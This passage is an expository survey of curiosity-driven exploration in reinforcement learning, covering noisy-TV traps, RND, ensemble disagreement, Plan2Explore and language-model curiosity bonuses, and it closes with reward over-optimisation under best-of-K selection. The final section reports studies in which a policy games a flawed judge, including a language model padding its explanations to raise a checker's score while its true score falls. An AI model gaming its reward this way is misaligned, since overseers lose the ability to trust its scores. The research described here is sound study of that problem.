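An experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) isolates this effect. The agent walks on a 30-by-30 grid, where each cell displays a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns in the left half never change, while every visit to a cell in the right half produces a new random pattern. When RND received the agent's position as input, the agent spent 52.8% of its last 5,000 steps in the left half. When RND received the pattern instead, the agent spent only 1.3% of those steps there.

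*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, by Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), compares RND with a method that has no exploration bonus and heads for states whose learned descriptions resemble the goal's. Both agents had to cross a maze of four rooms. In one room, an extra coordinate took a random value between 0 and 11 at every step. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as the goal-seeking agent did, and it kept going there after it had found the goal. The two methods differ in much more than their response to noise, so the ratio does not measure the effect of noise alone. The RND agent reached the goal in 90% of attempts without noise. Adding noise lowered its success rate modestly, by about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other method.

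A network can become familiar with the whole range of a single random number between 0 and 11. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) used a television with no such limit. Their agent carries it around a maze, and the action "watch TV" replaces the view with a fresh image of white noise. RND did worse there than an agent with no bonus. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found that RND got stuck in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when one action brought up random photographs. They suggest that whether RND escapes depends on how many new images the trap can produce.

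### Seeking surprise and seeking information

The same contrast has an exact form for agents that reason by Bayes' rule. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis and a set of browser demonstrations, compares several of them. Such an agent starts with a list of possible worlds and gives each world $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, its current probability of being the true one. The probability it assigns to an observation $e$ is the weighted average

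$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e).$$

An entropy-seeking agent earns more for observations that it thought unlikely. One version receives $-\log \xi(e)$, the same surprise reward as in the proof about the alarm, and another receives $-\xi(e)$. An information-seeking agent is paid for changes in its beliefs:

$$u(e) = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e).$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the weights before the observation, and $\mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e)$ is their entropy afterwards. This entropy measures how unsure the agent is about which world it is in.

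The rewards that the two kinds of agent expect are linked by an identity:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{Ent}(\nu) + \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\Vert\, \xi).$$

The left-hand side is the expected surprise. The first sum on the right is the noise, meaning the randomness within each possible world. The second is the expected information gain, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one world's predictions are from the average prediction. An agent that is sure a coin is fair expects one bit of surprise from every flip and no information. If it thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, it expects about 0.81 bits of surprise from the next flip, of which 0.5 is noise and 0.31 is information. In a world without randomness, the noise term is zero, so the expected reward is the same whether the agent is rewarded for surprise or for information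 gain.

Aslanides demonstrated the difference on a 10-by-10 grid with a noise source next to the starting point. The source produced observations uniformly at random from a set so large that each one was less likely than anything else the agent expected to find. Both entropy-seeking agents stayed beside it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally.

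The agents also differed under milder randomness, in a grid with no noise source where one cell dispensed a reward three times out of four. With a model that treated each cell separately, the information-seeking agent had visited 98.8% of the reachable cells on average after 200 steps, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the entropy seekers. With a model that assumed exactly one dispenser in the grid, the information seeker covered only 77.2%. Information gain depends on which worlds an agent considers possible, and once this agent had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn under its model and wandered at random.

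It also takes a lot of computation. The agent plans by simulating possible futures, and at every simulated step it has to update its beliefs and measure their entropy. Aslanides calculates that planning time grows with the square of the number of possible worlds. That is manageable for a small grid with a hundred candidate worlds, but a neural network that predicts camera images has no short list of worlds to go through. The repairs that follow are substitutes that need less computation.

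### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's revision of 1991 pays for improvement in the predictor. In the one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang test, the world model makes a prediction, trains once on the outcome, and then predicts the same outcome again. The reward is the first error minus the second:

$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}.$$

The coin shows a weakness in this version. The prediction is 0.5, the coin lands heads, and training moves the prediction a fifth of the way to the outcome, to 0.6. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which earns the agent 0.09. The next flip lands tails, so the prediction moves to 0.48, the error falls from 0.36 to 0.23, and the agent earns 0.13. The prediction is now almost back where it started, but the agent has been rewarded twice. The reward includes only the gains because it measures each update on the same flip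 that produced it.

Bhaskara and Wang measured the damage on the half-noisy grid. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary, and the world model learned to predict each cell's pattern from its position. They recorded the model's average error on the 450 learnable cells after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

| What the agent receives reward for | Final error on learnable cells | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
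|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, with the pattern as input | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step fall in error | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Nothing (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, with the position as input | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus a learned floor | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Rewarding the one-step fall in error worked far better than rewarding the error itself, but still worse than walking at random. The random walk does well here because the learnable half is next to the starting cell and there are no walls. It would do much worse in a maze with obstacles.

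### Subtracting the error that will remain

Curiosity-Critic, the method in the second-to-last row, starts from a more ambitious reward: the total improvement in the world model over everything the agent has seen so far. Computing that directly would mean re-testing the model on its whole history at every step. Most of the sum cancels, however. Take one visited transition, and let $e_t$ be the model's error on it at step $t$. Added up over all later updates, the improvement is

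$$(e_t - e_{t+1}) + (e_{t+1} - e_{t+2}) + \dots + (e_T - e_{T+1}) = e_t - e_{T+1}.$$

All that counts is the error at the time of the visit and the error left at the end of training. (The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.) The agent can't observe the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic $\phi$, estimates it:

$$r_t = e_t - \phi(s_t, a_t).$$

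The critic trains on the error that remains after each update. The one-step reward subtracts that same quantity, but the critic pools it over many visits and over cells in the same row or column. The critic's task is also easier than the world model's, since it predicts only how hard a cell is, not what the cell will show. On the noisy cells the true floor is about 7.07, and the critic came within 5% of it by step 400. If the critic underestimates the floor somewhere, the agent keeps returning there, and the extra visits give the critic the data to correct its estimate.

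With this reward, the world model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND with the position as input and 34,400 for the one-step fall. The method adds one small network with a single hidden layer, and the whole experiment ran on a laptop. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet shown how the method performs with camera images or in games.

The table also shows that the agent rewarded for rare visits spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random walk did, yet its world model's final error was more than twice as large. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time the agent spent on noisy cells, but the random walk spent more time on them, so that can't be the full explanation. Which cells an agent visits, and in what order, must also matter.

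A learned floor covers both randomness and anything else this particular world model will never learn to predict, such as the bunch of keys, even though the keys obey ordinary mechanics. This is useful if the aim is to make good use of the model's limited capacity, but it also means that the agent stops seeking out things that a better model could have learned.

### Estimating the noise directly

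Aleatoric mapping agents, the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, train a single network with two outputs. For each input it gives a prediction $\hat y$ and an estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ of how much the outcome will vary around that prediction. With its weights set to 1, the training loss for a single number is

$$\frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat\sigma^2.$$

Raising $\hat\sigma^2$ reduces the penalty for errors in the first term of the loss but increases the second term. For the fair coin, the loss is lowest at $\hat y = 0.5$ and $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The agent's reward is the squared error minus $\eta\hat\sigma^2$, where $\eta$ weights the noise estimate. With $\eta = 1$ and these predictions, the reward for each flip is zero.

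In grid mazes of four and six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. This made an agent rewarded for plain squared error explore far less, but the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the aleatoric mapping agent did better than RND and two other curiosity methods when random photographs were available, but worse than RND when they were not.

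The subtraction relies on the network distinguishing noise from error caused by a lack of data, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. In an unfamiliar room, the error is large because data are scarce. If the network attributes that error to noise, the bonus disappears where exploring would help. Noise estimates are also least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

### Monitoring learning progress

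Hou, An and Du (2025) return to rewarding improvement in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, but measure it differently. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the world model periodically instead of after every step. A second network learns to estimate the previous world model's expected error for a given observation and action. The reward is this estimate minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale.

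For the coin, the old and new models both predict about 0.5, so the expected old error matches the new error and the reward is about zero. The current model hasn't trained on the outcome used to test it, which removes the flaw in the one-step version. Under simplifying assumptions, including noise that follows a bell curve, Hou and colleagues also prove that the idealised reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero only when the model has learned nothing. If the reward used a single old error instead of the expected one, it could be negative even when the model had learned something.

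The experiments mostly favour Learning Progress Monitoring when noise is present. In a test with handwritten digits, where some transitions were fixed and others random, its reward for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Aleatoric mapping agents took about 400 steps, and until then gave a higher reward for one kind than the other. In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most positions when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when the idle action brought up random photographs (1,340). Without noise, it came slightly behind the best method.

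The drawback of this robustness is clearer in MountainCar, a simple task in which the agent drives a car in a valley. The figures are the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent reached, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
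| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Its lead with noise is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs, which was 14.6 points. The aleatoric mapping agent performed poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the results its designers reported and suggests that the method depends heavily on its settings or on the task. Hou and colleagues say their two networks need about as much computation as the aleatoric mapping agent and much less than methods that train several world models.

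Le and colleagues keep RND but add a memory of past errors. A network learns to reconstruct the pattern of each error, and the agent receives a bonus only to the extent that the reconstruction fails. Errors that follow a learned pattern therefore earn little bonus, even if they stay large. In the maze with the portable television, this raised RND's average task reward by about 25%, to 0.9, slightly above the 0.85 for an agent without any bonus. White noise still earned the largest bonus of all the views they measured, so the memory only weakened the attraction to it. On long runs of Montezuma's Revenge, the memory increased training time from 26 hours 24 minutes to 28 hours 1 minute.

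### Useless places and dangerous ones

A policy that maximises raw error goes wherever it finds the largest lasting error, whether or not that place is important. The agent in front of the television learns nothing and makes no progress, but it does no damage, and anyone watching can see what it is doing. A bad predictor is therefore not enough to push a policy towards harm or concealment. Noise within reach can even draw the policy away from errors that would matter more.

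Hard-to-predict states can also be deadly. Le and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid containing lava, where reaching the goal quickly earned close to 100 points. Agents averaged 78 points without a bonus, 25 with RND, and between 29 and 56 with three other error-based bonuses. The researchers attribute the lower scores to agents going to striking, unpredictable states near the lava and dying there. RND's results varied widely across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so some agents crossed the grid much more reliably than others. Adding the memory of past errors raised RND's average to 71.

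## Does rewarding disagreement between predictors work better?

Subtracting the noise from a prediction error requires an estimate of the noise, and that estimate can be wrong. An alternative is to train several predictors and reward the policy for going where their predictions differ. The idea comes from the older machine learning problem of choosing which examples to label when labels are hard to get.

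### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) studies a learner that chooses its own questions. A teacher knows a yes-or-no rule and will apply it to any input. The learner keeps a committee of models, each picked at random from all the rules that fit the answers so far. It looks for an input that half the committee labels "yes" and half labels "no", asks the teacher about it, and then picks a new committee.

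An even split is a sign of an informative question. Let $V$ be the volume of rules that still fit, and let $V^+$ and $V^-$ be the volumes that would remain after a "yes" and a "no". The expected information from asking about $x$ is

$$I(x) = -\frac{V^+}{V}\log_2\frac{V^+}{V} - \frac{V^-}{V}\log_2\frac{V^-}{V},$$

which reaches its maximum of one bit when the two volumes are equal. For most models nobody can calculate these volumes, but anyone can count a committee's votes.

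Seung and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a guessing game. The teacher thinks of a number between 0 and 1 and says whether each guess is too high or too low. Once the learner has narrowed the number down to an interval of length 0.01, a random guess falls inside the interval one time in a hundred, and the other guesses reveal nothing. A guess in the middle always halves the interval, so twenty of them shrink it to less than a millionth of its length. The larger the committee, the closer its questions come to halving the interval. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved that even with two members the error falls exponentially, as long as the information from each question stays above a fixed positive amount.

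The original analysis assumes that the teacher's answers contain no noise and that one of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right. The learner also tries random inputs until the committee members disagree on one, which takes longer as the members improve. In exploration, the policy replaces this random search by learning to reach inputs that cause disagreement.

### Five models and a bonus

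Pathak and colleagues applied the idea to exploration in 2019, using five forward models. Each one predicts a compressed description of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The models start from different random weights, and each trains on its own sample of the agent's experience, drawn with replacement. The bonus is the variance of the five predictions. It is small in a familiar corridor, where all five models have enough data to make similar predictions, and larger behind an unopened door, where the predictions still depend on the models' starting weights.

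The bonus fades on random outcomes because the models all converge to the same average. Suppose each model trains on its own $n$ flips of the fair coin. Its best prediction is the share of heads it has seen, which varies around 0.5 with variance $0.25/n$. The expected bonus for five models is

$$\mathbb{E}[i_n] = \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{0.25}{n} = \frac{0.2}{n},$$

where the factor $4/5$ appears because the formula measures the spread around the five models' own average. After 100 flips the bonus is 0.002, while the squared prediction error is still about 0.25. Over the first hundred flips, the disagreement bonuses add up to about 1, compared with 25 for prediction error.

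The calculation applies to a random outcome that follows a familiar input. A screen that keeps showing new images also produces unfamiliar inputs, and the five networks may disagree on each one. Noise can therefore still harm a disagreement agent in practice, as it did in MountainCar.

Because the agent can compute the disagreement bonus before acting, it can also learn from the bonus more directly. Prediction error depends on how the world responds, and the agent has no formula for that, so it has to try actions, receive scores, and estimate from many scores which way to change the policy. With disagreement, the program can calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in the action would change the bonus. Pathak and colleagues used these gradients only for tasks with short horizons, since training models to predict images many steps ahead was too difficult.

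### Digits, games and a robot arm

The first test with noise used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A good exploration bonus should eventually be the same in both cases, since there is nothing left to learn in either. Disagreement fell to almost zero for both, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s.

In a version of the maze tested with and without a television, the disagreement agent did about as well as an agent rewarded for prediction error when the television was absent, and better when it was present. Both agents also received a reward for reaching the goal. The disagreement agent also did better in Atari games with sticky actions, which here repeated the previous action half the time. In the ordinary, almost predictable versions of the games, it did about as well as earlier methods or slightly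 better, so its robustness to noise did not reduce its performance much.

Two substitutes for the variance of predictions did worse. One was the variance of the models' errors, which can be zero even when the models disagree. If the true value is 0.5, for example, predictions of 0 and 1 are equally wrong. The other was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network so that repeated passes give different predictions. Dropout would take less computation than training five models, but it explored less well than the ensemble in the sticky Atari games. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dropout may estimate uncertainty poorly. This may be because the random switching continues however much data the network has seen, so the spread of its predictions need not shrink to zero.

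The last experiment used a real robot arm with three objects on a table. For each action, the policy chose one of 224 × 224 locations, one of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push, for about 1.6 million possible actions. The researchers trained the arm for 700 interactions, then tested it for 80 steps on objects it had never encountered. The disagreement policy touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy rewarded for prediction error.

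The gap between 67% and 1% reflects differences in both the bonus and the training algorithm. The disagreement policy learned through direct gradients, while the error-based policy used REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error algorithm that needs many samples. In a simulated version of the task, the disagreement policy learned about ten times faster with direct gradients than with REINFORCE. The error-based policy also did much worse than random, which suggests that its training had collapsed. The experiment shows that the complete method works on a real robot, but not how much of its success came from rewarding disagreement.

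### Models that agree and are wrong

A mistake that all the models share earns no bonus, so the policy may never collect the data that would correct it. For example, if all five models wrongly predict that a switch will leave the lamp dark, the policy earns no bonus for pressing the switch.

Resampling the data does not prevent this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it cannot represent uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. If a robot has tried fifty switches and none did anything, every sample of its experience contains only switches that did nothing, and models fitted to those samples may all predict that the next switch will do nothing too. Different starting weights preserve some variety, as *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) notes,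 but that variety may not survive training where it matters. Osband and colleagues give each model a second network with fixed random weights and add the two networks' outputs to get the prediction. Training can cancel the differences between the fixed networks where there is data, but the differences tend to remain elsewhere.

Models can also share an error because they are all too simple, and in that case more data will not make them disagree. Suppose the true outcome is $x^2$, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each of the five models can represent only a straight line. With plenty of data, all five converge to the same flat line at $1/3$. At $x = 0$, they agree on $1/3$, although the true value is 0. Consistent with this, *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) reports that an ensemble's variance is a good guide to its uncertainty when the networks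 are powerful enough to learn the target.

This limit can help exploration. Five models that cannot predict how a bunch of keys will move may settle on similar average predictions, so the bonus for the keys shrinks and the robot moves on. But the bonus also disappears where a better type of model could have learned more. A disagreement bonus therefore sends the policy only to errors the models do not share, which may not be their largest.

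### Planning to explore

Computing the bonus before acting also makes it possible to plan for it. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced an agent called Plan2Explore, which practises exploring inside its own world model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The world model trains on all the camera images and actions collected so far, and learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers.
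2. Five small networks learn to predict the compressed features of the next image.
3. The exploration policy trains on sequences that the world model imagines, with the variance among the five networks as its reward.
4. The policy acts in the real environment for a while and adds the results to the data.

Agents that compute novelty from what they have already seen tend to return to places that were new on the last visit but may not be new anymore. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of RND, whose bonus does nothing to encourage a first visit. Plan2Explore can instead head for a place several steps beyond anything in its data. When Sekar and colleagues limited the planning to one step beyond past experience, performance dropped. However, a learned model generates the sequences used for planning, so the policy cannot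 plan to reach a place that the model never generates.

Sekar and colleagues also connect the bonus to information gain, which is the total uncertainty minus the noise. Aslanides's information-seeking agent is based on the same identity. All five networks use the same fixed amount of noise, so only the total uncertainty can vary. It is largest when the networks' predictions are far apart, and the variance of the predictions is an easily computed substitute for it.

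The researchers tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, giving it only camera images. It explored without any task reward, then received a task's reward function and learned the task inside its world model without further practice. It came close to Dreamer, an agent that had received task rewards throughout, and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop. With a simulated cheetah, the data Dreamer collected while learning to run forwards was no better than data from random exploration for learning to run backwards or flip in either direction. Plan2Explore's data worked for all four skills. Each result comes from three runs.

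Later systems build on the same design. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) pairs a disagreement-seeking explorer with a second policy that learns to reach chosen goals. In the driving system *InDRiVE*, training the disagreement networks does not change the world model's internal representations, so agreement reflects more data rather than a change in how the model represents the road.

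*EpicWorldModel* (2026) samples several possible futures from a single world model and treats the variance among them as disagreement. This removes the need for an ensemble, but the variance then includes the noise in the outcomes, unlike the variance among the average predictions of separately trained models. A perfect model of a fair coin would still generate heads and tails equally often, so the variance would stay at 0.25.

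### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), adapted these ideas to language models learning to solve mathematics problems, where a fixed rule rather than a learned judge checks the final answer. Such training often settles too early on a narrow set of solutions. Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often the model had produced each kind of solution, but their grouping method put most solutions in the same or neighbouring groups. They then tested two other signals, one from the policy (the "actor") and one from the critic, a network that predicts the reward from a partly written answer.

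The actor's signal measures how unlikely the policy found its own answer. For a response of $T$ pieces of text $o_1, \dots, o_T$ to a question $q$, it is

$$B_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

which is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. The program caps the bonus at a third of the size of the original reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the bonus at full weight can raise these to at most 1.33 and −0.67. A wrong answer therefore never earns a positive reward, but a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. The cap is necessary because the policy could otherwise earn reward by writing improbable nonsense.

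This signal involves no second model and no prediction about the world. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, objects to calling it curiosity for that reason. The paper argues that a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and to act where it expects those predictions to improve. It accepts that varied output can be useful, but argues that such output teaches the agent nothing about its environment.

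The critic's signal is closer to the disagreement bonus. The critic has several output heads on a shared network, and each forecasts the final reward from the text so far. The bonus is the standard deviation of these forecasts, so it rewards the policy for writing partial answers on which the forecasts differ widely. The fixed rule still decides whether the answer is correct, so the critic does not oversee the policy.

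Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplified linear assumptions, the critic's signal converges to a constant times a standard count-based bonus. The constant is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-\zeta)/\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ is the share of the data that each head trains on. It is zero when every head trains on all the data, but they used this setting for their main results with two and four heads. With four heads, training on all the data worked as well as training on half of it (average scores of 48.5 and 48.4). Any useful disagreement in that setting must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the heads' different starting weights. The signal still behaved somewhat like a count-based bonus, since it fell during training and was lower on training problems than on new ones.

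The experiments used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and two training algorithms. PPO uses a critic, while GRPO has none and compares several answers to the same question. Scores are average percent accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 48.2 |
| GRPO, actor bonus at constant weight | 48.2 |
| GRPO, actor bonus with linear decay | 48.7 |
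| GRPO, actor bonus with cosine decay | 49.7 |
| GRPO, actor bonus removed in abrupt steps | 50.6 |
| PPO | 46.5 |
| PPO, actor bonus | 47.7 |
| PPO, critic bonus with 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO, critic bonus with 4 heads | 48.5 |
| PPO, critic bonus with 8 heads | 48.1 |
| PPO, critic bonus with 16 heads | 48.6 |

The best versions gained a little over two points on average, and about 2.5 points on each of the two AIME competition sets with GRPO. The actor bonus helped only if its weight fell during training. The 50.6 score comes from the best of four schedules, which were compared on the same benchmarks used for the main result, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat. The tables also don't include the spread across repeated training runs.

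Dai and colleagues also describe a "calibration collapse" in ordinary GRPO training. The model initially gave higher probability to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but this gap shrank during training and eventually vanished, so the model's confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was right. With the actor bonus, the gap remained. They attribute this to the heavier penalty for confident mistakes, and prove that the bonus favours less confident answers among the wrong ones. The same proof shows that it also favours less confident answers among the correct ones, so this effect does not by itself explain why the gap remained.

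*Count Counts* (2025) points out that bonuses that add up a standard deviation at every step can overstate the standard deviation of the whole response. If a response has $H$ steps, each with an independent variance of 1, the total variance is $H$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{H}$. Adding the steps' standard deviations gives $H$ instead, which for 10,000 steps is 10,000 rather than 100. CDE's critic bonus is also a standard deviation at each step, although its cap limits the inflation. *Count Counts* uses a count-based bonus for the whole response and excludes irrelevant text, such as program code in a mathematics task that doesn't need it. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no study that compares such bonuses for language models on a shared benchmark.

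## How does selecting by a judge's score select the judge's errors?

In the mathematics experiments with curiosity bonuses, a fixed rule decided whether each answer was correct. No such rule exists for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice, so developers train a reward model, a judge that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the policy to maximise the judge's score, including whatever part of that score is error.

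### The best of K candidates

In best-of-$K$ selection, the policy writes $K$ answers to one prompt, and the program keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Without the prompt's offset, the formula given earlier for a judge's score becomes

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{error}.$$

Suppose all the candidates are equally good and each error is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the judge is right on average. With two candidates, the winner has an error of −1 only if both candidates do, which happens one time in four. The winner's average error is therefore 0.5. With ten candidates, the winner is overrated 1,023 times out of 1,024.

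When quality varies too, an answer can win by being good, by being overrated, or by a mixture of both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, a winner that scores $S$ points above the average has an expected error of

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,S .$$

When quality and the judge's error have equal variances, half of the winner's lead is error. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the same result in terms of correlation. The fraction of a perfect judge's quality gain that selection achieves equals the correlation between score and quality. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the possible gain.

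Selection also favours the kind of answer that the judge scores least reliably. For example, a judge might score 100 equally good candidates, 50 in a familiar style and 50 in an unusual one. Suppose its errors average zero for both styles, but have a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar answers and 3 for the unusual ones. The largest error will then average about 2.2 among the familiar answers and 6.7 among the unusual ones. The winner will almost always be an unusual answer, even though the judge doesn't score unusual answers higher on average. Training on such winners moves the policy towards answers that the judge scores unreliably, even without an exploration bonus.

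*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) gives a small example with three possible answers, where the worst answer also has the least certain reward estimate. The starting policy picks each answer equally often. Over 1,000 random draws of the reward estimates, a policy optimised on them was worse than the starting policy 39% of the time.

They also trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and had them score the same answers on a scale of 1 to 20. A typical standard deviation across the ten was about 2 points. Much of this spread arose because some models scored every answer higher than others did. The variance across models in the score difference between a better and a worse answer averaged only 0.09 on reasoning prompts but 2.37 on ordinary chat. How much error there is to select therefore depends heavily on the task.

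### When a higher score means a worse answer

If the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the selected answer still improves as $K$ grows, but more slowly than its score. Quality can stop improving if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. It can fall if the judge overrates something that makes answers worse, such as padding.

Researchers call this fall reward over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard experiment, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran in 2023. They used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, to imitate the gold model. With both best-of-$K$ selection and reinforcement learning, optimising against the proxy raised the gold score at first and then lowered it, while the proxy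 score kept rising. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the amount of optimisation. Retraining the proxy on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits reduce the unsupported part of the proxy score, which it treats as an economic "rent".

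A gold model is also a learned model and has errors. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by using a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. In the task, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, a program can list every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true score rewards the model for citing the relevant features and leaving out the others.

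The researchers then trained the model on deliberately flawed checkers while recording the true score. One checker rewarded any explanation whose cited features were enough to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. By the end of training, the checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

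Random mistakes about which features an explanation cited weakened the training signal but did not lead to padding. Using a language model as the judge did no harm in this task. The harm came from giving too much credit for something the policy could learn to do. The padding checker did worse than the exact score in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the size of the gap varied too much to predict.

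### Errors that judges share

Averaging several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab work out how much it helps when some of the mistakes are the same. They first put the judges' scores on a common scale. For $J$ judges whose errors are positively correlated, the error of judge $j$ on a response can be written as

$$e_j = c + u_j,$$

where $c$ is the error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is the part specific to judge $j$. Both average zero over the candidates. In the average score, the separate parts tend to cancel, but $c$ stays in full:

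$$\bar e = c + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} u_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If each judge's error has variance $s^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

The panel is then equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. This number is $J$ when $\rho = 0$ and 1 when $\rho = 1$.

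Disagreement among the judges depends only on the separate parts. If any offsets are the same for all judges, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Disagreement and the variance of the average error add up to exactly $s^2$. For judges of a given accuracy, when disagreement falls, this variance therefore rises by the same amount, and the average error is the error that selection can use.

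The next step is to ask how large the error of the selected response can be. Afrin and Shihab assume that extreme values of $\bar e$ are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. (Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian, and if the errors are in fact normal, $v$ is simply $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$.) For any positive number $\lambda$, the expected largest error among $K$ candidates then satisfies

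$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \bar e_k\Big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \bar e_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The selected response can't have a larger error than the largest one available, so its expected overstatement, meaning its average score minus its true quality, is at most

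$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant offset. The selected response also falls short of the best candidate by at most twice this amount on average. The candidates' errors need not be independent of each other for either result.

This is an upper bound on the overstatement, which may be much smaller. The bound also holds for a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay centred on zero and within the assumed spread at every step. Training can break that condition by moving the policy to responses where the judges' scores are systematically too high.

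### Four judges and a hundred candidates

Let $J = 4$, $s = 1$ and $K = 100$, with normal errors and no constant offset. The last column of the table gives the expected overstatement, assuming candidate quality is also normal, with variance 1, and independent of the errors.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement |
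|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2.40 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 2.92 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.03 | 1.77 |

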